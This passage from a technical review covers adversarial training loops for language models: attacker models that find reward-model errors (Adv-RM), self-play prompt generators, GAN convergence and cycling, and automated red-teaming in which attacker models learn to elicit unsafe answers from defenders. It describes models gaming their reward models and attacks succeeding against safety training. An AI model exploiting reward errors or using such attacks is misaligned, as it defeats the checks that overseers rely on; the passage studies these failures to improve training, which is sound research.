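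Its reward model trains with the Bradley–Terry loss on both pairs of golden and generated responses and ordinary human preference pairs. The human preference pairs limit the damage from labelling responses by origin, because they teach the reward model what makes one generated response better than another. They need a large weight because golden responses are expensive, and the reward model would otherwise overfit to the few it has. With the same amount of preference data, both the reward model and the language model performed better than their ordinary versions.

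Neither method can do the scoring unchanged in a loop that invents its own prompts, because a new prompt has no human-written answer. The loop would need people to write answers as it runs, or another source of trustworthy pairs. Chu and colleagues base the labels on how each answer was produced, which requires no human work but gives weaker labels.

### Training reward models on their own failures

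Instead of waiting for the solver to find an error, one can train a model to look for errors in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM. Its attacker is a language model that answers a fixed set of prompts and earns

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

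Here $R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is a second reward model, and $T(x)$ is the average score that an ordinary model gets on the prompt. The constant $C$ makes any answer that scores below $T(x)$ worse than any answer that scores above it. The attacker is therefore rewarded for answers that $R_1$ rates above average and $R_2$ rates very low. Suppose the two scores are $q+e_1$ and $q+e_2$, where $q$ is the answer's quality and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the reward models' errors. If $\lambda$ were 1, the quality would cancel and the attacker would earn $e_1-e_2$. Bukharin and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 8 to 12, which also rewards low quality.

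They attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. In each comparison, the reward model scored the attacker's answer above another answer. The table shows how often a judge agreed that the attacker's answer was the worse of the two.

| Reward model | Type of bad answer with a high score | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repetition of the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
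| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks barely transferred from one reward model to another. This suggests that the models' worst errors are largely independent, which supports averaging several reward models. The low figure of 24 per cent is a reason for caution, though, because Llama 405B often preferred the answers with gibberish. A second scorer can therefore have the same weakness as the first.

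An attacker that only maximizes the score is much less effective. In a version of the experiment with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model this way for three times as long as was best for its quality. Its answers scored above average with the target and extremely low with the gold model on only 1 to 3 per cent of prompts, compared with 93 to 100 per cent for Adv-RM. Adv-RM's success rate fell to 16 per cent without the extra weight on the second reward model, and to zero without the threshold. Serious errors could be found on nearly every prompt, but ordinary training rarely reached them, so a prompt generator rewarded simply for low scores may drift towards weak spots more slowly than the formulas suggest.

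The repair adds about 1,000 pairs of answers to the reward model's training data. In each pair, the preferred response is an ordinary, above-average answer and the rejected one is the attacker's. The reward model is then retrained from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models could train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. In the gold-model experiment, however, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main gain was stability. The procedure took three times as much computing time as ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled each other.

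A repaired reward model may still fail against a different kind of attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this for reward models and for models that rank search results. Some of their attacks misspell, delete or replace words in a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one, trying 256 edited versions per step for up to 512 steps. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a preferred response and succeeds if the score rises at all. Training against one attack often gave little protection from the others, while combining training methods protected against more of them and also improved the models at their normal task. Language models exploited the reward models less when those reward models had been trained with the combined methods. Reward models looked more robust than they were when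 the attacks could try only a small number of edits.

Most of this training targets only answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues penalize a reward model when a damaged text scores higher than the original, but not when a harmless change lowers a good answer's score. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, also looks only for overrated answers. A solver exploits these errors, but a prompt generator that is rewarded for low scores exploits underrated answers instead. Adv-RM could be reversed to search for prompts on which a second reward model scores the answers much higher than the one being trained.

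Tamber and colleagues test one two-sided method, which trains the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. This directly addresses the six-answer example, because paraphrases are equally good answers and should score the same. They left the method out of their combined method because it did little against deliberate attacks. That is not a reason to reject it for a loop that selects prompts by the spread of scores, because the problem there is ordinary variation between good answers.

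### The quality score in Language Self-Play

Some zero-sum runs of Language Self-Play degenerated, so Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to both roles' rewards. An untrained copy of the model gives each exchange up to seven points. Two of the points depend on whether the prompt has an identifiable task and a clear, specific instruction. The other five depend on the response, including whether it addresses the question and whether the user would probably like its style.

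For the solver, the sum of two scores is harder to exploit than either alone. The effect on the prompt generator is less obvious. Its reward is $-V(x)+V_Q(x)$, where $V$ is the reward model's average score for the answers and $V_Q$ the average quality score. If both measured quality on the same scale, with errors $E$ and $E_Q$, its reward would be

$$-(Q+E)+(Q+E_Q) = E_Q-E$$

The true quality would cancel, and the prompt generator would earn reward only for prompts on which the two scorers disagree. This is the principle behind Adv-RM, applied to prompts and to underrated answers. In practice, true quality cancels only partly, because the two scores have different scales and two of the seven points are for a clear prompt, whatever the answer. Those two points discourage nonsense, but the other five may push the prompt generator towards the reward model's errors.

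The results don't show such harm. In a second experiment, Kuba and colleagues started from a model already trained by reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. This model won 40.9 per cent of comparisons with the original model. Further training with the quality score raised the win rate to 43.1 per cent, while the zero-sum version lowered it to 40.0. Performance dropped on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests, and Kuba and colleagues attribute this to the orderly style of the generated prompts.

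The choice of reward model made a larger difference. Rising rewards led to better benchmark results with Skywork-Reward-V2, but with an older reward model from OpenAssistant they did not for any method, including ordinary training on the Alpaca instructions. So the earlier failures, such as the solver's habit of answering in Python, show that the reward model had exploitable errors, but not that the prompt generator had concentrated its prompts on them.

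Kuba and colleagues also print three generated prompts from different stages of training. The first, from after 500 iterations, is a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. The later two are requests for a submarine that dives to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank (after 1,000 iterations) and a new programming language in under 1,000 characters (after 1,500). The requests become harder to fulfil, so true quality may well be low whatever the solver writes. They may also be difficult to score. The solver's submarine design gave the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level. The correct figure is about 11 times, but a reward model that does not check the physics could miss the error.

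Three prompts are too few to establish a trend, and none of these experiments directly measured whether the generated prompts moved towards the reward model's errors. The claim that they do rests on the derivation and on related findings that fixed scorers get exploited, attackers can find serious errors in good reward models, and a loop with a retrained judge improves for longer. To test the claim directly, people or a stronger judge could rescore the answers from every round to see whether the reward model's error grows faster on generated prompts than on a fixed set.

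### Replacing the reward model with hints

G-Zero avoids the reward model's errors by not using one. Its prompt generator's reward, called Hint-$\delta$, is the average drop in log-probability that a hint $h$ causes across the $T$ tokens of the solver's unaided answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$\delta = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big]$$

If the hint halves the probability of every token, $\delta$ is 0.69. Hint-$\delta$ measures how far the hint changes the answer, but not whether the change is an improvement. A hint that asks for a different style would make the original answer less likely, and so would a false hint that the solver believes. Huang and colleagues' argument that $\delta$ can be large only if the question is hard for the solver and the hint supplies something it lacks is therefore too strong. A prompt generator that maximizes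 $\delta$ can exploit a different kind of error, in which the hints are misleading or merely stylistic.

The published figures are consistent with this concern. Among the question-and-hint pairs that G-Zero kept for training, the average $\delta$ was 0.060 for writing and 0.058 for explanations, but only 0.045 for mathematics and 0.040 for code. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the solver learns deeper reasoning from open-ended tasks. A simpler explanation is that a hint can change the wording of an essay more easily than the wording of a calculation.

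They also had to guard the reward against several shortcuts. Averaging over tokens stops the prompt generator from earning more reward by eliciting longer answers, but it seems to create a milder bias toward short ones, since $\delta$ tended to be higher for short answers (rank correlation of −0.41). A penalty of 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200 discourages long hints, and another discourages repeated questions.

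The solver's DPO training uses only the half of the answer pairs with the lowest $\delta$, so it discards the pairs that gave the prompt generator its highest rewards. Huang and colleagues discard them because very different answers are too easy to tell apart and because a hint with a high $\delta$ may reveal the solution. In their test of the filter, the average benchmark score rose from 33.95 before training to 34.96 with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65 with all of them and 34.04 with the upper half. The differences are small, but training on the upper half produced almost no improvement.

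A theorem in the paper guarantees that some round produces a nearly optimal solver, with an error that grows with the share of wrong labels. The theorem assumes that the answer with the hint is usually the better one, which is the point in doubt. Even so, two rounds of G-Zero raised the average score by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and by 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Chu and colleagues compared G-Zero with their own system, J-Zero, on a 4-billion-parameter model. G-Zero peaked after two iterations, at 47.4 on checkable tasks and 10.9 on open-ended ones, while J-Zero with its judge frozen reached 52.7 and 16.4. An imperfect, fixed reward model was therefore more useful than none. But J-Zero had an advantage because its judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on a large collection of preference data that G-Zero never used.

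## Cycling and failure to converge

The failures described so far leave a training loop stuck, either on a few prompts or on prompts that the reward model scores wrongly. A loop can also keep changing without improving, because each player adapts to behaviour that the other then drops. GAN researchers studied this problem in games small enough to solve by hand, where four outcomes can be distinguished. The players may diverge, moving farther from equilibrium with every step. They may circle it at a roughly constant distance, or approach it so slowly that training ends first. Or they may settle at a bad point, as a prompt generator does when it writes only the lowest-scoring prompt.

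### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to one parameter per player. All the real data sits at the point 0, and the GAN generator puts all its samples at a point $\theta$. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D(x)=\psi x$, where a high output means "generated". The objective is

$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$$

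The GAN generator lowers $L$ and the discriminator raises it, so the two parameters change at the rates

$$\dot\theta=-\psi f'(\psi\theta),\qquad \dot\psi=\theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the samples match the data and the discriminator is flat. Suppose the samples start to the right of 0. The discriminator tilts upwards on that side, which pushes the samples left, and it keeps getting steeper until they reach 0. Its slope is then at its maximum, so the samples overshoot. Once they are on the left, the discriminator flattens and then tilts the other way, which pushes them back to the right and past 0 again.

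Close to the equilibrium, the matrix of derivatives of these two rates determines the motion:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $\pm f'(0)\,i$, or $\pm i/2$ for this $f$. The real part of an eigenvalue determines how fast the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast the players rotate. Here the real part is zero, so the players only circle the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes.

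Real training takes steps of finite size $h$. If both players move at the same time, each step follows the tangent of the circle and ends slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium, the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$ per step, so a smaller learning rate only slows the divergence.

Alternating updates correct for this because the second player responds to the first player's new position. Near the equilibrium, each update moves points parallel to one axis by a distance that depends on the other coordinate. This movement preserves area, so a small disc of starting points can't shrink to a single point. Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating updates settled into stable cycles with no sign of convergence.

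The ordinary GAN loss, in which the generator maximizes $\log D(G(z))$, converges slowly. Its eigenvalues are also purely imaginary, but smaller terms in the equations weakly pull the players towards the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, the squared distance to the equilibrium eventually falls as about $8/t$, where $t$ is training time. Reaching a distance of 0.1 takes about 800 units of time, and reaching 0.01 takes about 80,000.

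The example is extreme because all its data sits at one point. Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges locally when real and generated samples both spread over the whole space. But images probably lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The discriminator can then keep a slope at right angles to that surface without being penalized, and this slope pushes generated samples off the surface.

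### Gradient penalties as damping

The R1 penalty charges the discriminator for having a slope at the real samples:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

In the Dirac-GAN this equals $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}$$

For any positive $\gamma$ the real parts are negative, so the players converge if the learning rate is small enough. With $\gamma=0.2$ the eigenvalues are about $-0.1\pm0.49i$, so the players rotate a lot and converge slowly. With $\gamma=1$ both eigenvalues are $-0.5$ and the rotation disappears. With $\gamma=5$ they are about $-0.05$ and $-4.95$, and the first makes convergence slow again.

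Mescheder and colleagues extended the local result to general GANs, assuming that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that training starts near the equilibrium. In their tests on two-dimensional data, R1 did only slightly better than training without a penalty. The difference was larger on images, where unpenalized training quickly collapsed, while training with R1 was stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 by 1024 resolution.

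WGAN-GP, a popular variant of the Wasserstein GAN, penalizes the critic when the length of its gradient differs from 1. In the Dirac-GAN this penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi|-1)^2$, where $\psi$ is the critic's slope. The slope has to be 0 at the equilibrium, but the penalty is zero only at a slope of 1 or −1. Near the equilibrium, the penalty pushes $\psi$ away from 0 with a force of about $\gamma$. Every critic update there therefore has a length of about $h\gamma$, and the players can't settle.

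Kim, Park and Hwang (2018), in *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN*, trace WGAN-GP's failure to converge to its use of the gradient's length, which has no derivative where the gradient is zero. They prove that training is locally stable when the penalty instead pushes the squared length toward zero. The result holds even if the penalty applies at points between real and generated samples, as in WGAN-GP, so the choice of points does not prevent convergence.

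Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice. Their negative result assumes a fixed number of critic updates per generator update. It rules out convergence to the exact equilibrium, but a GAN that keeps moving in a small region around the equilibrium could still make good images.

### Looking ahead and averaging

The game $f(x,y)=xy$, in which one player chooses $x$ to lower the value and the other chooses $y$ to raise it, has the same rotation in its simplest form. The table shows the distance from equilibrium when play starts at $(1,0)$ with a step size of 0.1.

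| Update rule | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | Stays between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty of $y^2/2$ on the second player | 0.008 |

The first value is $1.01^{50}$, since each simultaneous step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$. An extragradient step has two parts.

1. Both players take a trial step, to $\tilde x=x-hy$ and $\tilde y=y+hx$.
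2. They return to their starting positions and move according to the gradients at the trial point. The new $x$ is $x-h\tilde y=(1-h^2)x-hy$, and the new $y$ is $(1-h^2)y+hx$.

The extra terms, $-h^2x$ and $-h^2y$, pull both players towards the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1-h^2+h^4}$, or about 0.995.

Optimistic updates get almost the same effect with one gradient calculation per step instead of two. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, a player minimizing its loss moves by $-h(2g_t-g_{t-1})$. The expression in parentheses is the current gradient plus its latest change, which predicts the next gradient well if the opponent changes smoothly.

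*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved that optimistic updates bring the players' current strategies to equilibrium in games like $xy$ with any number of parameters. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved that this convergence is exponential with a fixed step size in games described by a square matrix of full rank. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proved that the extragradient version converges in a wider class of problems, which it calls coherent.

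Daskalakis and colleagues also trained a small Wasserstein GAN to find the mean of a normal distribution. With ordinary gradient descent, its estimate cycled around the true mean. Adding a gradient penalty, momentum or extra discriminator updates narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it. Optimistic updates converged, even when the gradients were estimated from reasonably large batches.

Older theorems in game theory usually cover the average of each player's strategies over the whole run. In the game $xy$, every step changes $x$ by $-hy_t$, so adding up $T$ steps gives

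$$\frac1T\sum_t y_t=\frac{x_0-x_T}{hT}$$

If $x$ stays bounded, the average of $y$ must approach 0. With alternating updates, after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the average of $y$ is within about 0.02 of equilibrium, while $y$ still swings between roughly −1 and 1. This argument fails for simultaneous updates because $x$ keeps growing, so the standard theorem assumes bounded strategies and a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. The convergence theorem for GPO is also about averages.

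Averaging is of limited use for neural networks. Playing the average strategy would require storing every past version of a model and picking one at random for each prompt. Averaging the weights is easier, but it gives a different strategy, which the theorems don't cover because a network's loss is not convex in its weights.

### When a prompt game would cycle

A simple model shows when a prompt generator and a solver would behave like $x$ and $y$. Suppose the solver has two skills, A and B, and practising one costs it some of the other. It answers A-prompts correctly with probability $\frac12+s$ and B-prompts with probability $\frac12-s$. The prompt generator writes A-prompts with probability $\frac12(1+u)$ and earns reward when the solver fails. The solver's average accuracy is then

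$$\tfrac12(1+u)\left(\tfrac12+s\right)+\tfrac12(1-u)\left(\tfrac12-s\right)=\tfrac12+su$$

This is the game $xy$, apart from the constant. When the solver is weak at A, the prompt generator shifts to A-prompts. The solver practises A and forgets B, so the prompt generator shifts to B-prompts. The game cycles because the solver forgets. If it could learn each skill without losing the other, it would master both and the cycle would end.

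Real training loops probably have some damping. If extra practice on one skill has diminishing returns, the accuracies become $\frac12\pm s-ks^2$, and the term $-ks^2$ acts on the solver much as R1 acts on the discriminator. An entropy bonus for varied prompts damps the prompt generator's swings in the same way. A KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model also helps, but a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model only makes the steps smaller.

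Long training phases counteract this damping. Mescheder and colleagues show that when each player takes several steps per turn, alternating updates keep circling only while $\sqrt{n_1n_2}\,hf'(0)\le2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the players' numbers of steps and $h$ is the step size. In the game $xy$, 1 replaces $f'(0)$, so with a step size of 0.1 the updates diverge if each player takes more than 20 steps per turn. At that step size, J-Zero's 5 and 15 steps would give 0.87, and GPO's 400 and 200 would give 28. These numbers don't transfer directly, because the learning rates of language models are on a different scale. Probabilities also can't grow without limit, so a loop with long phases would swing between extremes instead of diverging.

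Optimistic updates don't fix this either. During a long phase the opponent is frozen, so the change in a player's own gradient contains no information about how the opponent will change next. To look ahead, the prompt generator would have to train against an estimate of the solver after its next phase, such as a temporary copy trained on the current prompts.

### Signs of cycling in language models

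To distinguish the four outcomes, one can save both models after each round and test every solver on the prompts from every round.

| Outcome | What the tests would show |
|---|---|
| Divergence | Swings in prompt types and skills that grow each round |
| Stable cycle | Prompt types that disappear and return, and skills that the solver loses and relearns |
| Slow convergence | Changes between rounds that keep getting smaller |
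| Bad fixed point | Prompts that stop changing but teach the solver little |

Loops that write mathematics questions have mostly shown the last pattern. Dineen and colleagues found that diversity changed sharply between the first two rounds and then hardly changed again. Li and colleagues do describe "cross-iteration mode cycling" in R-Zero, but their evidence is that new questions increasingly resemble old ones. A prompt generator that kept using the same few templates would produce the same result. Evidence of a cycle would also have to show that those questions disappeared in the rounds between.

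Better tests come from safety training, where the prompt generator is usually called the attacker and the solver the defender. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) identify forgetting and the attacker's collapse onto a few strategies as the two main failures of this kind of training. They measure forgetting by replaying attacks that worked in an earlier round and averaging the change in their success rate.

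This measure misses much of the forgetting it is meant to detect. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time at first, 10 per cent after the defender trains on it, and 80 per cent a few rounds later. The defender has forgotten what it learned, but the measure records an improvement of 10 percentage points because it compares the last figure with the first. Comparing each attack's current success rate with its lowest earlier rate would reveal the relapse.

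Yu and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other, which avoids this problem. Later defenders gave fewer unsafe answers against any given attacker, and later attackers succeeded more often against any given defender. Attackers from the same round as the defender succeeded between 1.56 and 3.44 per cent of the time, and attackers from earlier rounds succeeded at most 1.88 per cent of the time. A cycle would have reversed these trends for some pairings. But the success rates are so low that the trends depend on a handful of unsafe answers, and the test would miss a cycle that completed between two saved rounds.

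The same study found a different kind of loss in an earlier method. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the two models in turns, each against a frozen opponent. Yu and colleagues tested its attacker on four models that were not used in training. The attacker succeeded 43.9 per cent of the time after 150 steps but 14.3 per cent after 300, less than the 33.5 per cent of an untrained attacker. The attacker from their own system improved from 63.5 to 67.7 per cent over the same steps. So the *MAGIC* attacker lost general ability while training against a single partner. The decline could be part of a cycle or a lasting collapse, and two checkpoints from a single run are not enough to tell which.

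Frequent switching between the roles should reduce the swings that long phases cause. In their study of online self-play for safety, Liu and colleagues updated one shared model in both roles throughout training. The defender started behind and improved steadily, while the attacker's success declined. The published curves show no large oscillation, but they are averages over three runs, so cycles that peak at different times would partly cancel out.

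Training the attacker and defender together also kept the attacks varied. Against a frozen defender, 86.3 per cent of attacks ended up using a single tactic, as classified by GPT-4o. When both roles learned, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. This variety makes collapse less likely but does not rule out cycling, because a generator that moves from one tactic to the next can look varied over a whole run.

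Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. They assume that refusing always earns a reward of zero, so the defender can always get at least zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, which has a negative reward, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, and the pair would not be in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium. In the game $xy$, for example, simultaneous training moves away from it.

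### Replaying old prompts and opponents

Replay is the most common remedy for cycling. It goes back to fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a modern version. For each episode, it draws the opponent from a pool of saved models. It picks the latest model with a set probability and otherwise picks uniformly among the earlier ones. The opponent stays fixed within an episode, and the mix changes only when a new model enters the pool.

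In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied cycling in Core War, a game in which short programs fight for control of a simulated computer. GPT-4.1 mini writes and edits the programs, and each round searches for one that does well against the winners of the last $K$ rounds. The researchers counted cycles of three winners, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Raising $K$ from 1 to 10 reduced the number of these cycles by 77 per cent.

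Part of that reduction follows from the definition. If every new program beat all its predecessors one on one, no such set of three could exist, since the latest would have beaten the other two. The count therefore partly measures how well the search achieved its goal. Results against human-written programs that played no part in training are a more independent measure, and by that measure the programs improved over the rounds whatever the value of $K$, even with a single past opponent. The experiment changed only the programs, not the language model's weights, so it can't show whether a trained solver forgets.

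In a prompt loop, old prompts take much less space to store than old models. In the two-skill model, the choice of prompts to replay matters a great deal. Replaying equal numbers of A- and B-prompts dilutes the prompt generator's influence, which slows the rotation but doesn't damp it unless practice has diminishing returns. Replaying the mix from the last few rounds makes the cycle slightly worse, because the solver keeps practising a skill after the prompt generator has shifted to the other one. Favouring prompts the solver currently fails adds a pull towards balance, in the form of a term proportional to $-s$ in the solver's update. R1 adds the same kind of term for the discriminator.

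Two safety methods replay prompts in this third way. Yu and colleagues store every successful attack with two counts, its later successes $a$ and its failures $b$, starting at 1 and 0. The estimated threat is

$$\frac{1+a}{2+a+b}$$

A new attack therefore starts at 2/3. At the start of each round, the method multiplies both counts by a factor such as 0.9, so old evidence loses weight and the estimate becomes less certain. To choose attacks for replay, it draws a random value from each attack's probability distribution and takes the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks that are dangerous or rarely retested.

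*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores attacks that the defender handled badly and replays them. An attack's replay priority is the defender's latest shortfall in reward on it plus a bonus that favors rarely replayed attacks. After each replay, the defender's new reward replaces the old one, and the attack is removed from the pool if the new reward reaches a threshold.

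Both pools discard the prompts that would reveal forgetting. Wang and colleagues remove an attack after one good answer, which may have been luck. Yu and colleagues wait until the estimated threat falls below 0.45, which takes at least two safe answers. Once an attack is removed, replay can't detect or correct a later relapse unless the attacker rediscovers the attack. R-Diverse also keeps solved questions in its memory, which protects better against forgetting but uses more training on questions the solver may already know.

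Agents can also lose useful skills outside adversarial games. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) studied agents that store skills in a library of limited size and delete the least-used ones when it fills up. As the tasks changed, new skills displaced older ones that were still useful. Merging similar skills and protecting valuable ones from deletion reduced the loss. A prompt pool could similarly limit forgetting by keeping a few solved examples of each type.

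None of these results isolates the effect of replay on cycling in a loop that trains both a prompt generator and a solver. Yu and colleagues also reward attackers for covering 120 combinations of risk and style, which could explain much of their system's stability. A clean test would be to run the same loop with and without replay and compare how often solvers start failing again on prompts from earlier rounds.

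### Preference games between two response models

Another group of methods aims to make the final model converge without averaging. In these games, two response models answer the same prompt, and a preference model gives the probability that one answer beats the other. Such a model can represent circular preferences, where answer A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't, because it gives each answer a single score, which puts the answers in order. With circular preferences, a model that always trains to beat its latest copy can cycle through the three answers forever. The goal is an equilibrium policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent.

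In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) add a KL penalty that keeps both players near a fixed reference model. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference. They prove that the current policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, with an error of order $1/T$ after $T$ steps.

In the game $xy$, penalizing each player by $\tau/2$ times its squared distance from a reference point makes the eigenvalues $-\tau\pm i$, so the players spiral inwards. But they converge to a point away from the true equilibrium unless the reference is an equilibrium. With $\tau=0.1$ and a reference at $(1,0)$, the penalized game's equilibrium is about 0.1 from the true one.

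*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes the shift by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. In the example, each replacement cuts the remaining distance to about a tenth if the players reach the penalized equilibrium first. *Extragradient Preference Optimization* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds a trial step like the one in the table above. It is guaranteed to converge exponentially in the penalized game, with a slower guaranteed rate in the original game.

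The proofs treat the policy as a table with one probability for each possible answer, and they assume training can adjust each probability independently. They also assume a fixed preference function and a fixed distribution of prompts. Both players choose from the same set of answers, so they are interchangeable and a single model can stand in for both. But a prompt generator and a solver have different moves and different rewards, so they are not interchangeable.

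Some of the mathematics would still apply if a prompt generator joined the game. With a fixed scorer and opposed rewards, the payoff is $\sum_{x,y}\mu(x)\pi(y|x)r(x,y)$, where $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the prompts and $\pi$ those of the answers. This is linear in each player's probabilities separately, so general results on extragradient methods cover the tabular version. But the damping is less reliable, because training usually applies the solver's KL penalty only to prompts that the generator writes, and a rare prompt therefore receives almost no damping. Proofs that need a minimum amount of damping would have to keep every prompt's probability above some floor, as the entropy version of GPO's theorem does.

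Many prompt loops break the assumptions more seriously. In R-Zero, for instance, the two rewards are not opposites, and the scorer changes as the solver learns.

The largest gap in these proofs is that they leave out forgetting. In a table, the solver can improve its answer to one prompt without changing any other, so it never forgets and nothing makes it cycle. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so practice on one skill can damage another. Preference games can cycle even in a table because the preferences may be circular, and these methods solve that problem. None of the proofs include shared weights, which a convergence theorem for prompt generators and solvers would need to do.

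## When one player overpowers the other

A training loop cycles only while each player can still react to the other. If the discriminator in a GAN gets too far ahead, the generator receives almost no gradient and stops learning. The generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves, even though GAN theory seems to require a strong discriminator, because the generator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence only against an optimal one. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why the updates get worse.

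### Why a perfect discriminator stops the GAN generator

A GAN generator typically turns a hundred or so random numbers into an image with thousands of pixel values. Its outputs therefore lie on a thin surface that takes up no volume in the space of all possible images, just as a curve drawn on paper takes up no area. Real images probably lie on a thin surface too. The two surfaces may cross, but unless they line up exactly, almost no samples fall on the crossing. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that some discriminator can then tell real samples from generated ones with perfect accuracy.

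The proof is simplest when the surfaces don't touch. Suppose every real sample is at least a distance $\delta$ from every generated one. A discriminator can then output 1 within $\delta/3$ of any real sample, 0 within $\delta/3$ of any generated one, and change smoothly in between. This discriminator is optimal, and it is flat around every sample. The GAN generator learns from the discriminator's slope at its own samples, so it learns nothing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also stays at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close the surfaces are, so a GAN generator that has almost matched the data has the same loss as one that produces static.

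A real discriminator is never exactly perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bound the gradient for an imperfect one. If its output and slope together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than $\varepsilon$, the gradient of the GAN generator's original loss is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the GAN generator's weights affect its samples. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers this limit from $0.11M$ to $0.001M$.

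To check the theory, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze its generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. Its error fell rapidly even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images looked good. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by about five orders of magnitude in one case. Anyone training an ordinary GAN therefore has to train the discriminator long enough to make the generator's gradient accurate, but stop before the gradient vanishes.

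### Remedies in GAN training

The oldest remedy is the substitute loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, $-\log D(G(z))$, often called the non-saturating loss. Let $a$ be the discriminator's raw score before the logistic function turns it into a probability. The rate at which the loss changes with $a$ has size $D$ for the original loss and $1-D$ for the substitute. For a generated image that the discriminator gives a probability of 0.001, these rates are 0.001 and 0.999. For both losses, the gradient with respect to the image is this rate times the same slope of $a$ with respect to the image. The substitute therefore makes the update larger but doesn't improve its direction, and it also amplifies the errors in a nearly flat discriminator.

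Arjovsky and Bottou's measurements fit this account. With the substitute loss, the gradient became larger and noisier as the discriminator trained, and updates based on it made the images worse. They also prove that if the discriminator's errors are independent random noise, the updates follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean or variance. They admit that the independence assumption is too strong. Their noise model would also let the discriminator's output, a probability, fall below zero, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

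A second theorem shows that, when the discriminator is optimal and the real and generated distributions overlap, training on the substitute loss minimizes $\text{KL}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}})-2\,\text{JSD}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}})$. The first term heavily penalizes unrealistic samples but barely penalizes missing modes. The second has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. Arjovsky and Bottou see this as the reason GANs make convincing images but drop modes.

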